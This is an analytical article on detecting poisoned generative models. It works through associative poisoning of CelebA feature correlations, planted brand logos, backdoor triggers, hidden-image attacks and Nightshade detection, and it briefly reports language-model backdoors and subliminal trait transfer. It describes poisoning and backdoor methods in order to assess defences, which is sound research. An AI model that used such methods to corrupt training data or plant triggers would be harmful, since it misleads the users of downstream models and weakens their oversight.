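# Detecting Poisoned Generative Models by Eye, by Feature Counts and by Fidelity Scores

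## What poisoning does to a generative model and what a defender can examine

A generative model is a neural network that produces new images, text or records resembling its training examples. Poisoning means deliberately altering those examples, or the finished model, to change what the model produces. Developers collect pictures from the open web, hospitals and companies share synthetic data, and hobbyists download ready-made image generators, so the people who rely on a model often had no part in making it. The defender is whoever has to decide whether someone tampered with the model.

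### How a generator learns from examples

Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, treat the training pictures as draws from an unknown probability distribution, $p_{\text{data}}$. A distribution in this sense assigns a probability to every possible picture, and so also fixes how common smiles are, or smiles together with hats. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\phi$ until the network's own distribution, $p_\phi$, lies as close to $p_{\text{data}}$ as it can get. Nobody can write $p_{\text{data}}$ down, so the training program works from the examples. In the standard version, maximum likelihood, it minimises

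$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\phi(x_i),$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the training pictures. The sum is small when the network gives high probability to the pictures in the set.

Diffusion models, which many current image generators use, achieve the same goal less directly. Training adds random noise to the pictures, in amounts from slight to overwhelming, and the network learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step.

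In the formula, each example contributes one equally weighted term, regardless of where the example came from. If someone alters 5% of the pictures, 5% of the terms change. Training then fits the parameters to the altered collection, which changes the generator's outputs. A generator poisoned through its data has still fitted that data well, which is one reason a check on general image quality may raise no warning.

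Generators copy the poisoning imperfectly, though. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, trained image generators on sets in which they had changed how often two features occur together, and the change was often weaker in the generated images than in the training data. They attribute this to generators reproducing fine statistical relations only roughly, especially for rare combinations, and to mistakes by the classifiers that labelled the generated images. Either way, a defender who has only outputs is often looking for a weaker change than one who has the training data.

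### Three kinds of tampering

Tampering can change the associations between features. A feature is a property that an image has or lacks, such as eyeglasses, or a measured quantity, such as average redness. In an example from Mohus and colleagues, an attacker might tie a medical diagnosis to one sex, so that a model trained on the altered data produces the diagnosis mostly in men. Each picture can still look normal, because some men do have the diagnosis and the attack only changes how many of them appear. In associative poisoning, the variant that Mohus and colleagues introduced, the frequency of each feature also stays the same.

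Content that recurs across a training set can appear in a model's output even when nobody asks for it. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Silent Branding Attack*. They first fine-tuned (trained further on a small set) the public text-to-image model SDXL on pictures of the same toy in various places and styles, with captions that never mentioned it. The toy then appeared in every picture they generated from plain prompts such as "a cozy campfire scene". Next they blended brand logos into a set of high-quality images. When all the training images contained the logo, 45% of the generated images did too; when half contained it, about 26% did; when a quarter contained it, 10.5% did. These are averages over eight invented logos, none of which the prompts asked for. The logo appeared in the generated images very roughly half as often as in the training images.

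A model with a backdoor, by contrast, misbehaves only when its input contains a particular pattern, called a trigger. In an early case, *Poisoning Attack on Deep Generative Models in Autonomous Driving*, Ding, Tian and colleagues poisoned a model that removes raindrops from road pictures so that it also turned a red traffic light green. In the triggered version, the light changes only if a chosen object, such as a certain street sign, is also in view, and an ordinary test drive would probably never include that object. The usual way to put a backdoor in a diffusion model, described in *GoodDiffusion* (2026), is to mix clean training pairs with pairs whose input contains the trigger and whose output is a fixed target image. The finished model returns the target for triggered inputs and normal pictures for the rest. Some backdoors need no poisoned data. EvilEdit, a method described in *Backdoor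 Sentinel* (2026), plants one by editing a small number of parameters in a finished model.

Planting a trigger can take much less altered data than changing an association. *A small amount of bad data can 'poison' even the largest AI* (Nolan, 2025) reports a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which 250 documents planted a trigger in language models of every size tested. Changing an association works through the distribution of the whole dataset, as Mohus and colleagues point out, so the attacker has to alter a fair share of the data. That should help the defender, if the defender counts the right features.

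### Marginal and joint frequencies

The right thing is easy to miss. The marginal frequency of a feature is how often it appears when one ignores everything else. A joint frequency is how often a particular combination appears. Take two invented sets of 1,000 portraits each:

| | Set A: hat | Set A: no hat | Set B: hat | Set B: no hat | Row total, either set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 100 | 400 | 180 | 320 | 500 |
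| No eyeglasses | 100 | 400 | 20 | 480 | 500 |
| Column total | 200 | 800 | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Sets A and B each contain 500 people with eyeglasses and 200 with hats, so counting the two features separately gives the same results for both. But half of the hat-wearers in set A have eyeglasses, the same proportion as in the whole set, while 90% of those in set B do.

Once the totals are fixed, a two-by-two table has only one free number, since any one cell determines the other three. A single measure can therefore express the association. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is a common choice:

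$$\text{MCC}=\frac{n_{11}n_{00}-n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{n_{1\cdot}\,n_{0\cdot}\,n_{\cdot 1}\,n_{\cdot 0}}}$$

Here $n_{11}$ counts the images with both features, $n_{00}$ those with neither, and $n_{10}$ and $n_{01}$ those with just one. The denominator contains the product of the four totals. The coefficient runs from -1 to 1 and is 0 when the features occur together exactly as often as expected by chance. The MCC is 0 for set A and 0.4 for set B.

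Mohus and colleagues rank tampering by the simplest count that would reveal it. At level 0, the number of samples has changed, which the defender can detect by counting them. At level 1, one feature's marginal frequency has changed, and at level 2, a joint frequency has changed but the marginals have not. Each level takes more work to check. With 40 yes/no features, for example, there are 40 marginal frequencies but 780 pairs. For all of these checks, the defender needs the correct values from a clean reference, which is often missing. The features must also be labelled, and an attacker may choose a property that nobody thought to label.

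### Who needs the answer, and what they can examine

Some of the people with the most at stake never use the generator themselves. Researchers and companies use synthetic data in place of sensitive records, such as medical images, because real patients' data is hard to share. If the generator has the wrong associations, so will any diagnostic model or table of statistics built on its output. People who download models are another large group at risk. Platforms such as Hugging Face and Civitai host both models and training sets, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, notes that backdoors can survive fine-tuning.

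What these people can find out depends first on what they have. Their access is usually called white-box, grey-box or black-box, but authors disagree about what grey-box means. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defences, uses it for everything between full access and none, such as having the weights without the training data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it only for investigators who have logs and prompts but no weights. Naming what someone has, such as the weights or the logs, is therefore safer than relying on these labels.

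**The training set.** A defender who has the training set is best placed to find changed associations and repeated content, because they can count features and pairs directly without training or running a model. They can also check the files against cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that the publisher computes from the original files. Vassilev and colleagues recommend this for data gathered from lists of web addresses, because an attacker can buy a lapsed domain and replace what it serves. A matching hash shows that the files are the ones the publisher released, but not that the publisher's own copy was clean. Filters that score one image at a time are weak against repetition. Jang and colleagues got better results by giving the AI model GPT-4o several images at once and asking about the set as a whole, but found this too expensive to develop further. Vassilev and colleagues warn that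 finding poisoned items in a very large corpus may be very difficult. Inspecting the data also cannot reveal a backdoor that someone later edited into the weights.

A defender who has the model weights can generate as many samples as time allows, under any prompt, and so can run every check that relies on outputs. They can also look for unusual connections or activations, search for inputs that act as triggers, and compare the weights with an original if one exists. Most published backdoor defences suit this position, and Abad and colleagues count nearly 60% that apply after training. These defences tend to rely on assumptions about the trigger. One method for language models recovers poisoned samples directly from the weights, but *ToxScreen* (2026) notes that it assumes a single fixed phrase at the start of every prompt. Such tools are poorly suited to detecting changed associations. Mohus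 and colleagues expect an altered association to produce much the same activations as a natural one, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

Full access to the weights does not, in general, guarantee that a defender can detect even a trigger. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, for a large class of feedforward networks, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that leaves the weights statistically almost indistinguishable from honest ones. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the network maps to unusually similar outputs. The theorem covers only that class of networks and that kind of backdoor, so it does not settle the case of image generators.

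A defender who has **only the outputs** can look at samples, count features with a classifier, compute a fidelity score such as FID, and measure which features occur together. A defender who can send prompts to the model can also draw more samples and try suspicious inputs, but one who has received a fixed file of synthetic records can do neither, and so cannot test for triggers. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) places people who download language models among those who can only send inputs and read replies. That seems a little strict, since a downloaded open model comes with its weights, though its user usually lacks the training data and an untampered original.

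### Missed detections, false alarms and statistical power

Any check can miss a poisoned model or dataset, or raise a false alarm on a clean one. Moving the threshold to reduce one error increases the other, so a detection rate cannot be interpreted without the false-alarm rate. Jang and colleagues found, for instance, that GPT-4o rejected their poisoned images only about as often as it wrongly rejected untouched originals, so a rejection gave almost no information about whether an image was poisoned.

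False alarms also increase with the number of checks. If a defender tests all 780 pairs of 40 features at the usual 5% significance level, a clean set will produce about 39 false alarms on average.

Missed detections are harder to notice, because a check that misses tampering gives the same result as a check on a clean model. Whether a result of "no difference found" can be trusted depends on the test's statistical power, which is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. Power increases with the size of the difference and the number of observations, and decreases as the observations vary more. Suppose that a feature appears in 20% of a generator's images. The margin of error for its measured frequency is about 8 percentage points either way in a sample of 100 images, and about 0.8 in a sample of 10,000. A shift of 3 points would probably go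 undetected in the smaller sample but would be clear in the larger one.

Mohus and colleagues trained ten clean and ten poisoned copies of one generator, each with a different random seed, and measured how often high cheekbones appeared in each copy's faces. A Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether values in one group tend to exceed those in the other, gave p = 0.315. They concluded that the null hypothesis of no difference holds, which is too strong a conclusion. A p-value of 0.315 means that two groups from the same distribution would differ at least this much about 31% of the time, not that there is a 31% probability that the groups are the same.

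The twenty frequencies also vary widely, from 0.058 to 0.506, with a standard deviation of about 0.12. Assuming they are normally distributed, a rough calculation shows that comparing ten models with ten would detect a true shift of 5 percentage points only about one time in seven. The shift would have to reach about 16 points for an 80% chance of detection. The conclusion may still be right, since the poisoning was designed to keep the feature's frequency fixed in the training data, but the test adds little support for it. Generating more images from each model would not help much, because most of the variation is probably between models that differ only in their random seed. A more powerful test would need more models, each of which takes four to eight days to train on a single graphics processor.

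## A tampering that leaves every feature's frequency unchanged

Those twenty models come from the experiments on associative poisoning that Mohus and colleagues published in November 2025. The attack relies on the simple arithmetic of two-by-two tables.

### What changes in the table

Let $P_{11}$, $P_{00}$, $P_{10}$ and $P_{01}$ be the four cells of the table for two yes/no features, as shares of all images and with the same subscripts as in the MCC formula. Associative poisoning adds a quantity $\varepsilon$ to the two cells where the features match and takes the same quantity from the two where they differ:

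$$P_{11}+\varepsilon,\quad P_{00}+\varepsilon,\quad P_{10}-\varepsilon,\quad P_{01}-\varepsilon.$$

Each marginal frequency is the sum of one matching cell and one differing cell, so $\varepsilon$ cancels:

$$(P_{11}+\varepsilon)+(P_{10}-\varepsilon)=P_{11}+P_{10}$$

$$(P_{11}+\varepsilon)+(P_{01}-\varepsilon)=P_{11}+P_{01}$$

A positive $\varepsilon$ makes the features occur together more often and a negative one less often. Any $\varepsilon$ works as long as no cell falls below zero. The marginals stay exactly the same in the training data, but whether they do in the generated images depends on the generator and has to be measured.

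The MCC responds to $\varepsilon$ in a straight line. When one puts the altered cells into its formula, the $\varepsilon^2$ terms cancel, and because the four cells add up to 1, the numerator grows by exactly $\varepsilon$:

$$\text{MCC}_{\text{after}}=\text{MCC}_{\text{before}}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{P_{1\cdot}\,P_{0\cdot}\,P_{\cdot 1}\,P_{\cdot 0}}}$$

If each feature appears in half the images, the denominator is 0.25, so moving 1 percentage point into each matching cell raises the MCC by 0.04.

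Mohus and colleagues also use mutual information (MI), which measures how much knowing one feature reduces the uncertainty about the other:

$$\text{MI}=\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\ln\frac{P_{ij}}{P_{i\cdot}\,P_{\cdot j}}$$

Each term in MI compares a cell with the value it would have if the features were independent. MI is 0 when they are independent and grows as the association strengthens, whether positive or negative. For weak associations, MI is close to half the square of the MCC, which doesn't preserve the MCC's sign. A defender who tracked only MI could therefore get the same value before and after an association reversed.

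### High cheekbones and sex in CelebA

The paper's worked example uses CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity pictures with 40 yes/no labels each. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, call it the largest and most widely used dataset in research on facial attributes. The two features are high cheekbones and being male. $\varepsilon$ is 0.29, which is the largest possible value because it leaves no men without high cheekbones.

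| Share of training pictures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Male, high cheekbones | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Not male, high cheekbones | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Male, no high cheekbones | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Neither | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| All with high cheekbones | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| All male | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| MCC | -0.24 | 0.94 |
| MI | 0.03 | 0.57 |

Before the change, 31% of the men and 55% of the women have the high-cheekbones label. Afterwards, all of the men and about 5% of the women have it.

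The association vanishes between those two states, at an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.06, where the MCC and the MI are both zero. The attack can therefore erase a real association as well as plant a false one, and anyone who does not know the true figure would see nothing unusual in a table with no association.

### What the generators learned

To test whether generators learn such a change, Mohus and colleagues trained two, Diffusion-GAN and DDPM-IP. Diffusion-GAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network makes images while another learns to tell them from real ones. It adds noise, as diffusion models do, to stabilize training. DDPM-IP is a diffusion model. They used images from CelebA and Recipe1M, a collection of food photographs with recipes, all shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. They tampered with the data by replacing whole pictures with others that had the desired combination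 of features, so every picture in the poisoned set was real.

For each setting, they trained ten clean and ten poisoned models and used classifiers to label the generated images. DDPM-IP did not train stably on Recipe1M, which left six cases. The table gives the average over the models in each group.

| Feature pair | Generator | MCC, clean | MCC, poisoned | MI, clean | MI, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
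| Mouth slightly open / lipstick | Diffusion-GAN | 0.131 | 0.483 | 0.008 | 0.119 |
| High cheekbones / male | Diffusion-GAN | -0.135 | 0.440 | 0.009 | 0.093 |
| Mouth slightly open / lipstick | DDPM-IP | 0.018 | 0.201 | 0.000 | 0.022 |
| High cheekbones / male | DDPM-IP | -0.063 | 0.161 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Olive oil / eggs | Diffusion-GAN | -0.143 | -0.117 | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| Vanilla extract / baking soda | Diffusion-GAN | 0.000 | 0.275 | 0.000 | 0.031 |

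The MCC rose significantly in all six cases, but by very different amounts. In Diffusion-GAN, the association between cheekbones and sex went from mildly negative to clearly positive. The MCC for olive oil and eggs rose by only 0.026 and stayed negative. Mohus and colleagues count that as a success too, because results varied so little between seeds that comparing ten models with ten was enough to detect a tiny shift. The shift would hardly matter to anyone using the images. The measurement was also least reliable for this pair, because olive oil is often invisible in a photograph of the finished dish and the classifiers for olive oil and eggs were the least accurate of the eight.

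The cheekbones case on DDPM-IP shows that MI loses the direction of an association. The MCC rose from -0.063 in the clean models to 0.161 in the poisoned ones, and the test on it gave p < 0.001. The test on MI gave p = 0.031 for the same models, because the clean models already had a little MI from their negative association.

In the same images, Mohus and colleagues saw no visible difference and found no significant shift in either feature's frequency, but FID differed significantly in some cases.

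### An unexplained number of replacements

In the worked example, the attacker replaces 70,170 training pictures, or 58% of the set. Mohus and colleagues took their replacements from pictures they had held out of training, and they write that this limits replacement to 20% of the whole dataset. Of those roughly 40,500 pictures, only about 5,300 would show men with high cheekbones, going by the shares in the table above, but the example needs 35,085.

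The cap assumes that each picture is used at most once. They don't say whether they kept to this, but the results show that they almost certainly reused pictures or had some other source of them. If each held-out picture went in at most once, the pictures of men with high cheekbones would have run out at an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.043, after replacing some 9% of the training set. The MCC in the data would then have risen from -0.24 to only about -0.06. Adding the pictures set aside for validation, another 20% of the dataset, would have raised it to only about 0.11. Yet the poisoned Diffusion-GAN models produced faces with an average MCC of 0.44.

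With a supply of 5,300, each held-out picture of a man with high cheekbones would appear nearly seven times on average. A defender who has the training files could find these copies by hashing the files, without knowing which features to test. CelebA does contain natural duplicates, and Wu and colleagues confirmed 5,068 pairs with the same facial appearance. But copies from the web often differ in brightness or other edits, whereas this kind of tampering would add tens of thousands of exact copies. The exact copies would be a side effect of how this experiment obtained its pictures, though, and associative poisoning in general doesn't necessarily produce them.

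Reuse would also leave the poisoned set with far fewer different pictures, perhaps 67,000, compared with about 121,600 in the clean set. Less variety doesn't plausibly explain the 0.58 rise in the MCC, but it could well affect subtler comparisons between clean and poisoned models, including FID.

### Why only part of the association comes through

If the poisoned data did have an MCC of 0.94, Diffusion-GAN reproduced a little under half of it and DDPM-IP about a sixth. The clean models similarly weakened the natural association, from -0.24 in the data to -0.135 and -0.063. Generators therefore seem to weaken associations of any origin, at least as measured through a classifier, so these results don't show that they resist poisoning.

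How much of the loss is the classifier's doing? Mohus and colleagues give a ROC value for each feature, the probability that the classifier scores a random picture with the feature above a random one without it. It is 0.993 for male and 0.923 for high cheekbones. Suppose that the errors on the two features are independent. The measured association is then roughly the true one multiplied, for each feature, by

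$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1,$$

where sensitivity is the share of pictures with the feature that the classifier recognises, and specificity is the share of pictures without it that the classifier correctly rejects. If the classifier's scores follow bell curves, the ROC values correspond to factors of about 0.92 and 0.69, which multiply to 0.63.

With a perfect generator, the measured association would then be about -0.15 when clean and 0.59 when poisoned. Diffusion-GAN is fairly close, at -0.135 and 0.440, so much of its apparent loss may be measurement error. DDPM-IP falls well short of both figures. The same classifier labelled both sets of faces, so most of the gap between the two generators probably comes from the generators, unless DDPM-IP's faces were much harder to classify. This calculation is rough because errors on the two features may well be related. For instance,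 if a classifier partly infers cheekbones from signs of sex, the measured association could be too strong.

The training labels are another source of loss, which Mohus and colleagues do not list. Their attack chose pictures by CelebA's labels, but the generators saw only the pictures. When Wu and colleagues had two people label 1,000 CelebA pictures independently, the two disagreed about high cheekbones in 512, about as often as they would have by chance. They disagreed about whether the person was male in 23. CelebA's own cheekbone labels are less arbitrary than that suggests, since they differed in only 343 of the 5,068 duplicate pairs. People agree almost perfectly about whether a mouth is slightly open, but about 21% of CelebA's "no" labels for it are wrong. An attacker who relies on such labels plants a weaker association in the visible faces than in the table of labels.

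Borderline cases add to the problem. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, trained generators on CelebA and compared how often each feature appeared in the data and in the output. They found that some features lie on a spectrum, with many pictures close to the line where the classifier switches from no to yes, so a slight change in the faces moves many pictures across it. High cheekbones, a slightly open mouth and lipstick, three of the four CelebA features in the poisoning experiments, behave this way, but being male does not.

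Work on how diffusion models learn suggests a more specific reason why the generators copy fine statistical relations only roughly. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (Bardone, Merger and Goldt, 2026) found that these models first learn the relations between pairs of input values (pixel values, in an image) and only later the relations among larger groups. In a simplified model of the data, the paper proved that the number of examples needed grows linearly for pairs but at least cubically for one kind of higher-order relation. If the pairs and the larger groups share a correlated underlying structure, however, linear growth is enough for both.

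Recognising high cheekbones takes many pixels, and so does recognising a man, so the association between them is presumably one of the harder relations to learn. *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* (2025) is consistent with this. In its experiments, diffusion models learned local structure first and correlations between distant parts of a sample later. If the same holds here, DDPM-IP might have reproduced more of the planted association after longer training. Mohus and colleagues stopped training at about 16 million images, counting repeats.

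None of this establishes that GANs are generally more exposed than diffusion models. Zhang and colleagues found that both BigGAN, which is a GAN, and a small diffusion model preserved the frequencies of single features less faithfully than a large diffusion model did. Size and training may matter as much as the type of generator.

### How much tampering has a measurable effect

The 58% in the worked example is an extreme case. In a separate test on Diffusion-GAN, Mohus and colleagues varied the share of the data that the attacker controls from 0 to 30%, in 5-point steps. They used the mouth and lipstick pair, trained ten models at each step, and compared each group with the clean one after 5 million training images.

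| Share controlled by the attacker | p-value for the change in MCC (two-sided) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.162 |
| 10% | 0.038 |
| 15% | 0.017 |
| 20% | 0.002 |
| 25% and 30% | below 0.001 |

The p-values for MI are identical at every step, which is unsurprising because the test uses only the order of the values. MI therefore adds no independent confirmation.

A 5% attacker's share probably had a small effect that ten models against ten could not separate from seed-to-seed variation, since the measured association grew roughly in proportion to the share, as expected from the formula for the MCC. The table therefore does not show that 5% is a safe limit. The 10% threshold applies only to this pair of features and this number of models. A defender with one suspect model and no clean ones would need a much larger change to detect the tampering. The comparison at 0% gives a p-value of exactly 1, evidently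 because it compares the clean group with itself, so the test does not estimate how often a new group of clean models would raise a false alarm.

Altering "10%" of the pictures could mean that the attacker controls a tenth of the data or that the attacker replaces a tenth of it. Each feature appears in a little under half of the CelebA pictures that Wu and colleagues used to study duplicates, and the two are only weakly associated, so about half of the pictures have exactly one of the features. If the attacker controls 10% of the data and replaces only the pictures of this kind, about 5% of the whole training set is replaced and the MCC in the data rises by about 0.1. If 10% of the whole set is replaced in this way, the MCC rises by about 0.2.

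Mohus and colleagues elsewhere use "extent" to mean $\varepsilon$ itself. Under that definition, an extent of 10% would mean replacing 20% of the pictures. The definition cannot apply to the whole test, because an extent of 30% would require removing more pictures from the differing cells than they contain. The smallest change with a significant effect was therefore probably between 5% and 10% of the training pictures.

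### Average colours

The evidence is weaker for features that are quantities. Mohus and colleagues tested the average red, green and blue of each picture. Here they measured association with the Pearson correlation coefficient, which for yes/no features is the same thing as the MCC. In theory the principle carries over neatly. Suppose that two samples $i$ and $j$ out of $n$ trade their values of $Y$ but keep their values of $X$. The list of values for each feature stays the same, and so do its mean and spread, while the covariance changes by

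$$\frac{1}{n}(X_i-X_j)(Y_j-Y_i).$$

The correlation rises whenever this is positive, but Mohus and colleagues prove that the same trade can raise or lower MI, depending on the rest of the data. Average green cannot be traded between real pictures without changing anything else, so the experiment substituted similar pictures and preserved the averages only approximately.

Mohus and colleagues tried both strengthening and weakening the link between each of the three pairs of colours on Diffusion-GAN. Only one of the six attempts, weakening the link between red and green, differed significantly from the clean models at the 5% level, with p = 0.014 for the correlation. If the six attempts were independent and had no real effect, at least one would still reach that level about a quarter of the time. They also describe the strengthened link between green and blue as significant at the 10% level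 for both measures, but they list a p-value of 0.31 for its correlation.

They then repeated three of the attempts on DDPM-IP. They succeeded in weakening the link between red and green and the link between red and blue, with p-values below 0.01 for both measures. This fits the finding of Bardone and colleagues, because an average colour is a sum of pixel values, and the correlation between two such sums depends only on pairs of pixels. The attempt to strengthen the link between green and blue significantly weakened it instead. Average colours in CelebA are already strongly correlated, which leaves little room to strengthen the link but does not explain why it weakened. The same models produced pictures with significantly higher average green and blue than the clean models did, so the marginals did not stay fixed.

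## Inspecting samples by eye

Looking at pictures takes very little effort, so it is a natural way to begin checking a generator or a training set. A reviewer can look for one altered picture among clean ones, or for signs that a whole collection has changed although every picture in it looks fine. Looking for altered pictures would not reveal the CelebA poisoning, because it only replaced real photographs with other real photographs. Backdoors and planted logos do alter individual pictures, and two research groups have tested whether people can see the alterations.

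### Spotting one altered picture

*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on classifiers whose builders have too few training pictures and use an image generator to make more. Some of the generated pictures of one class carry a trigger, which the generator adds while it is still forming the picture. The labels stay correct, so a reviewer can't find the poisoned pictures by looking for wrong labels. A classifier trained on the real and generated pictures gives the attacker's chosen answer for 72% of test pictures that carry the trigger, on average over six datasets.

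The human test used 200 groups of five pictures from each of three datasets, with one poisoned picture in each group. Twenty participants, who had been told what triggers usually look like, had to identify the poisoned picture. Guessing at random would be wrong 80% of the time.

| Dataset | Wrong picture chosen |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-S (low resolution) | 80.78% |
| ImageNet-10-S | 80.43% |
| Cars | 79.45% |
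| Average | 80.22% |

Participants may have had a little skill, too small for these figures to show. If every participant judged all 200 groups, each figure rests on 4,000 choices and has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points. The true margin is probably wider, because many participants would choose the same picture if it had a faint flaw. Even if the 4,000 choices were worth only 200 independent ones, the margin would be about 5.5 points, and participants would have found the poisoned picture at most about one time in four.

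Forcing a choice is a good design because the result doesn't depend on how willing people are to call a picture suspicious. But the test included no easily visible triggers, so it is hard to know how well these participants would have done at spotting one. Xiang and colleagues also point out that generated pictures contain flaws even without a trigger, which makes a trigger harder to pick out. The same trigger might be easier to see in ordinary photographs.

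Jang and colleagues' study of planted logos included an easy case. Participants acted as someone assembling a training set and were warned that an attacker might have manipulated some of the pictures. They saw 25 pictures with a blended-in logo and 25 originals, one at a time, and accepted or rejected each. For each rejection they had to choose a reason, such as poor quality or a mismatch with the caption, and only rejections for manipulation counted as detections.

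Participants rejected between 0.5% and 1.5% of the pictures as manipulated, with similar rates for altered and original pictures. They easily caught logos of similar size that the researchers pasted in at random places, so they were evidently paying attention. At a rejection rate of 1.5%, a reviewer who looks at 25 altered pictures has about a two in three chance of accepting all of them.

Some of this may be reluctance to flag pictures. People who expect most pictures to be fine may accept a doubtful one, and a forced choice might have revealed a little more skill. Jang and colleagues also left out pictures in which the insertion had visibly failed, and they don't state how many people took part. The result still reflects ordinary data curation fairly well, since reviewers there don't have to pick out a suspect picture.

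All 25 altered pictures carried the same logo, but the test showed them one at a time. A reviewer would have had a much better chance of noticing the repetition with the pictures side by side. GPT-4o did better when given several pictures at once, because after detecting one copy of the logo it detected others more easily. Jang and colleagues give only a few worked examples of this, without a detection rate, and GPT-4o still missed some poisoned pictures. They didn't test whether people also do better with several pictures at once, though a sheet of thumbnails is easy to make and would probably help for the same reason.

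Knowing what to look for helps too. In a separate test, Jang and colleagues showed people the logo first and then asked whether it appeared in pictures from the poisoned model. People said it did in 85% of the pictures where a logo-finding program had detected it, and so did GPT-4o. This figure can't be compared directly with the rejection rates of around 1%, because the pictures were different and the program had already selected them. The test also had no logo-free pictures, so it doesn't measure how often people would see a logo that wasn't there.

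### What software finds that people miss

A program designed to detect a particular kind of change can find it even when it is too faint for people to see. The clearest case involves Nightshade, a tool artists use to discourage companies from training on their work. For example, it slightly alters pictures of dogs so that a model trained on enough of them produces cats when someone asks for a dog.

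Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, built a detector that caught 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and passed 100% of clean ones. Because Nightshade is freely available, they could make as many poisoned examples as they liked and train a network on them. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains how the network works:

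1. An encoder suppresses the content of the picture, such as the dog and the grass.
2. A decoder reconstructs only the pattern that the tool added.
3. The program computes the entropy of that reconstructed pattern, a measure of how varied its values are. A clean picture should yield an almost empty pattern with low entropy.
4. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, the program flags the picture and can subtract the pattern from it.

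Foerster and colleagues present this as an attack on artists' protections, but someone guarding a training set can use it as a filter. It also worked on Glaze, a related tool, and a single network could recognise several kinds of alteration.

The near-perfect score applies to poisoning methods the network has learned. A University of Cambridge summary describes LightShed as identifying pictures altered with known techniques, and the score doesn't show how well it would do on an unfamiliar one. False alarms also matter at scale, even with a test score of 100%. In a collection of 100 million pictures, a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would flag 10,000 clean ones, and ruling out a rate that low requires testing tens of thousands of clean pictures.

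Some alterations hide a second picture. Many text-to-image models are latent diffusion models, which use a fixed encoder to compress each training picture and learn only from the compressed version. Two pictures that look nothing alike can have nearly the same compressed version. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Disguised Copyright Infringement of Latent Diffusion Models*, used this to hide the letter A in photographs of a water bottle. When they taught a model a new concept from only four of these photographs, it drew the hidden letter. A person searching the training set for the letter would have found only water bottles.

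Lu and colleagues propose a two-step check. The defender first runs every training picture through the model's own encoder and flags any whose compressed version is unusually close to that of a protected picture. The defender then runs each suspect's compressed version through the decoder. Because the decoder works from the compressed version alone, its output should look more like the hidden picture than like the suspect picture.

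The search needs a list of pictures that someone might have hidden. Decoding doesn't need a list, so a defender with enough computing time could decode the entire set and look for pictures that decode to a different picture. Both steps require the right encoder, and neither applies to a model that learns directly from pixels.

General-purpose filters have done worse than these specialised ones. Dataset builders often use CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches its caption, to remove poorly matched pairs. In experiments by Jang and colleagues, blending a logo into a picture changed that score by only 0.008 on average, so a picture that passed the filter without the logo would almost always pass with it.

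Xiang and colleagues tried two defences against their invisible trigger. Neural Cleanse, which inspects a trained classifier by trying to reconstruct a trigger, did not flag the classifier on any of three datasets. DataElixir, which uses a diffusion model to clean the training pictures, lowered the attack's success rate by 16 to 21 percentage points but left it above 50% on all three.

A logo is easier to search for than a trigger because it is a recognisable object. To measure their own attack, Jang and colleagues used an object detector to mark anything resembling a logo and a second network to compare each marked area with the known logo. A defender usually doesn't know which logo to look for, but could compare the marked areas with one another to find a recurring design. This seems a promising extension of the set-based checks, although Jang and colleagues didn't test it.

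A signal can be even better hidden in text. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on those lists, and it named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. A human reviewer would see only numbers in the lists, and language models asked to find the trait in them could not do so reliably. The trait generally did not pass between models with different starting weights, which suggests that the signal consists of statistical patterns specific to one model.

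None of these programs would catch the tampering with cheekbones and sex, which is detectable only in the collection as a whole. The replaced pictures are unedited photographs, so LightShed has no added pattern to reconstruct, and the decoder returns the same face that went in.

### Noticing that a collection has changed

Mohus and colleagues describe the output of their poisoned generators as visually indistinguishable from that of the clean ones, and conclude that people cannot detect the attack by inspecting samples. They base this on grids of sample pictures printed side by side, and did not run a study with reviewers.

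The grids support the narrower claim that no single face looks tampered with and that the clean and poisoned generators make similar mistakes. However, a small grid is poor evidence of whether a person could notice the changed association.

Take a grid of 24 faces and two unrelated features that each appear in half of all pictures. Call a face a match if it has both features or neither. Each face then has an even chance of being a match, so the grid will contain 12 matches on average, with a standard deviation of

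$$\frac{\sqrt{24}}{2}\approx 2.4.$$

When each feature appears in half the pictures, the MCC is roughly the number of matches minus the number of mismatches, divided by 24. Replacing one mismatch with a match raises the MCC by 2/24, or about 0.08. If the generator has no association between the features, the grid's MCC has a standard deviation of about 0.2. Such a generator will fairly often produce a grid with an MCC of 0.2 or -0.2, and about one grid in twenty will have an MCC above 0.4 or below -0.4.

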